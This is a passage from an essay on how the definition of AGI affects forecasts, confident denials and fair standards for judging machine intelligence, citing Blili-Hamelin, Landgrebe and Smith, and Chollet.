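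These forecasts still need to specify the harness, because "An AI will solve ARC-AGI-3 by October 2026" turns out true with one harness and false with the other. No list of abilities amounts to general intelligence either, and people who worry about losing their jobs or losing control of machines mostly worry about general intelligence.

In a 2025 position paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to give up AGI as a goal as well as a word. They argue that it creates an illusion of agreement among people who want different things, encourages untestable claims, and disguises choices about values as technical questions. They recommend pursuing several specific goals at once and giving people outside the field a say. This is sensible advice about how to spend research money, but it leaves open whether a machine will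 match people in every area, which could happen whether or not anyone should aim for it.

### Confident denials need a definition too

If several definitions are equally acceptable, the safest rule is that a machine is clearly AGI only if it meets all of them, and clearly not AGI only if it meets none. Philosophers apply the same rule to vague words such as "bald". By this rule, Astra is neither clearly AGI nor clearly not AGI.

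A claim that AGI will never exist is even harder to defend under this rule. Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is impossible, not merely distant or difficult. Their claim would have to hold on every reasonable definition, including the one in *Nature*, which existing machines may already meet. They can avoid this problem by defining AGI as a machine that reproduces human behaviour in detail, but most definitions don't require that.

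The probability of AGI also depends on the definition. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI by 2030 is certain on one definition, has a 50% chance on a second and a 5% chance on a third. The average is about 52%, which isn't the forecast for any of the three definitions, so it is better to report the probabilities separately. A very low overall figure is also hard to justify. Someone who puts the chance at 1%, but admits a one-in-ten chance that the person asking means a particular definition, can't give AGI on that definition more than a 10% chance.

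Both sides can also avoid admitting they were wrong by changing the definition after the result. An enthusiast whose forecast fails can redefine AGI as a spiritual concept. A sceptic can decide that whatever machines have just learned to do never required intelligence, as many people did after computers won at chess. Changing a definition is sometimes justified. Block's imaginary table, for example, is a good reason to stop relying on conversation alone as a test of intelligence. A new standard is fair if it would have seemed reasonable before the result and if people could pass it.

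Chollet has suggested a standard that needs no definition. In his view, AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By this standard, sceptics can prove their case by finding one such task, and enthusiasts are right if nobody can find one. ARC Prize is already working on its next test. The standard won't satisfy Feser, who thinks no performance could be enough.
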